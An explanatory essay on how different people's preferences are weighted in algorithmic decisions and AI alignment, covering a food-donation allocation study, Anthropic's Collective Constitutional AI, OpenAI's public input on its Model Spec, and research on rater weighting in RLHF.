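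Over a year, the researchers worked with staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations. Each participant made 40 to 50 choices between pairs of imaginary recipients. The recipients differed in travel time, local poverty, how recently they had received food and several other factors. Software then estimated how much each factor mattered to that person. Participants could also write their own scoring rules.

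Of the 15 people who chose between the two kinds of model, ten preferred the one the software had learned from their choices and five preferred their own rules. One participant rejected a learned model that matched 90% of his answers in favour of rules that matched 76%. He thought a policy should come from principles, not from a series of individual cases.

When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. A staff member sees the top 12 and makes the final choice, so the models' vote is advisory.

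All but one participant wanted the groups to have different weights. The researchers averaged their suggestions, which gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. These weights reflect both competence and stake. Participants gave staff the most because staff run the service and know it best, and donors the least because their involvement ends when the food leaves their premises.

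These percentages understate the power of the staff. If each group votes as a bloc on a choice between two recipients, staff need only one other group's support to win. Each group divides its votes equally among its members, so a person's influence depends on how many others from the same group take part. The three staff members had about 15 votes each out of 100. Donors had the smallest weight as a group, but if only the 15 people who finished every individual session voted, each of the two donors would have 5.5 votes, more than the 4.8 for each of the five people from recipient organisations.

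The people who eat the food had no votes. The researchers explain that the charity had no contact details for these people, who also had little experience of how the service worked, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. This was practical, but it left those with perhaps the most at stake dependent on others to speak for them.

In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had, without reducing efficiency. The comparison supports the design as a whole but can't show whether the unequal weights contributed to the improvement.

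### Public votes on a chatbot's principles

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, let members of the public help write a constitution for a chatbot. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans used the online platform Polis to propose rules and to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's proposals. The average participant voted on 34 of the 1,127 statements.

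Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. The researchers then selected statements using a measure called group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share of one group that agrees by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100. A statement supported by 90% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one scores 0.18. A statement supported by 60% of each group scores 0.36 and ranks higher, although only 600 people support it, compared with 830 for the first.

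Everyone could cast the same kind of vote, but each member of a smaller group had more influence on the score. In this example, if ten people in the smaller group change their minds, that group's level of support moves by ten percentage points, compared with about one point if ten people in the larger group do the same. The measure protects minorities that the software recognises as a group, but not people whose views differ from both groups.

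The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The two models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and disability. The researchers had to merge similar statements and rewrite them as instructions for training, so some of the difference may come from the researchers' wording.

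The vote did not bind Anthropic, although the company later added a principle from the experiment, about disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Anthropic's staff wrote the January 2026 constitution with comments from outside experts.

OpenAI's 2025 exercise was a less direct way to turn people's opinions into written rules. Participants from 19 countries each reviewed five to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. If every ranking counts equally, someone who reviewed 20 prompts has four times the influence of someone who reviewed five. An AI model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

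Researchers and AI models then looked for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce these disagreements. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they wanted. Its internal review also considered safety policy, product plans and risks that the rankings couldn't show, such as whether a more permissive rule would make mass manipulation easier. There are good reasons for such a review, but the company says it is less likely to adopt public proposals that affect its highest-level rules, so the public has the least influence over the most important ones.

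OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in more public feedback of this kind. It does not commit OpenAI to following the results.

### Moral theories as voters

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that ethical principles, rather than people, could serve as the voters. A chatbot's answers would be ranked according to each principle, and a voting method would combine the rankings. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman had tried a related idea in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021), using simulated agents that faced versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means harming someone else.

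The agents had to act without knowing which moral theory was correct. In one version, software representing each theory had a budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. A theory's votes counted for more if the designers thought it more likely to be correct, so the method combined a vote budget with outside weights. When only one decision remained, the best strategy for the software was to spend its whole budget, so the votes no longer showed how much was at stake for each theory.

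### The case for and against equal weight

Whether raters should have equal weight depends on why the developer is asking them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three reasons. If raters are an extension of the designers, the developer should choose people who are likely to judge answers as the designers would. If their judgements are evidence about which answers are good, the developer should choose people who know the subject, and log-odds weights might make sense. If raters have authority because they represent the public, a random and representative sample is especially important.

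A single set of ratings can serve more than one of these purposes. Giving doctors' ratings extra weight makes sense when they judge whether medical advice is safe, but not when they judge whether a chatbot should discuss religion.

Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether AI feedback should satisfy anonymity, which rules out giving some voters more weight than others, but they argue that the method of combining opinions should be explicit. They propose having several people rank the same answers and combining the rankings with a chosen voting method before fitting the reward model. They also propose estimating how a representative sample of the population would rate each answer, which could correct for having too many raters of one kind. Both proposals would let outsiders see and criticise the weights. The second relies on predictions of what people want, which can be wrong.

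Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that different groups may deserve different weights at different stages of development. These stages include deciding whether to build a system, collecting data, labelling it and choosing what the system should aim for. For example, people who live near a planned surveillance system might have more say over whether to build it than over the details of its software.

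Bachmann and colleagues want the weights to be decided democratically, perhaps by a council that discusses them with advice from experts. This would stop developers from using technical arguments to overrule the public, but the council would also need a voting method. The WeBuildAI researchers used one possible method, averaging participants' suggested weights and counting each suggestion equally. People can therefore use an equal vote to agree on unequal weights, though the result still depends on who takes part.

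*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under certain conditions, pooled feedback has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that picks one rater and follows that rater's preferences. Each rater's chance of being picked equals their share of the comparisons. The conditions include that raters always choose the answer they prefer and that each rater's share of the comparisons is the same for every question.

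If raters who supply 60% of the comparisons prefer brief answers, such a chatbot gives brief answers about 60% of the time. Unlike in the Borda result, the chatbot varies its answers instead of always giving the one with the highest score. This kind of lottery gives people no reason to misstate their preferences, and even a small minority sometimes gets its way. But people have equal influence only if they supply equal numbers of comparisons.

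Wojtowicz and colleagues propose estimating each person's preferences separately and then choosing explicit weights for their welfare. Even with equal weights, someone with stronger preferences has more effect on the total, unlike in an equal vote. In the paper's model, people who choose more consistently appear to have stronger preferences, so a careful rater could count for more than a distracted one who wants the same thing.

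The same approach can maximise total benefit while limiting how much any person or group loses. In the college-advice example, a limit on the harm to low-income students could keep the grant information in the chatbot's answers without giving those students extra votes. The developer would need to know which users have low incomes and how much they lose without the information, and someone would have to decide how much harm is acceptable.
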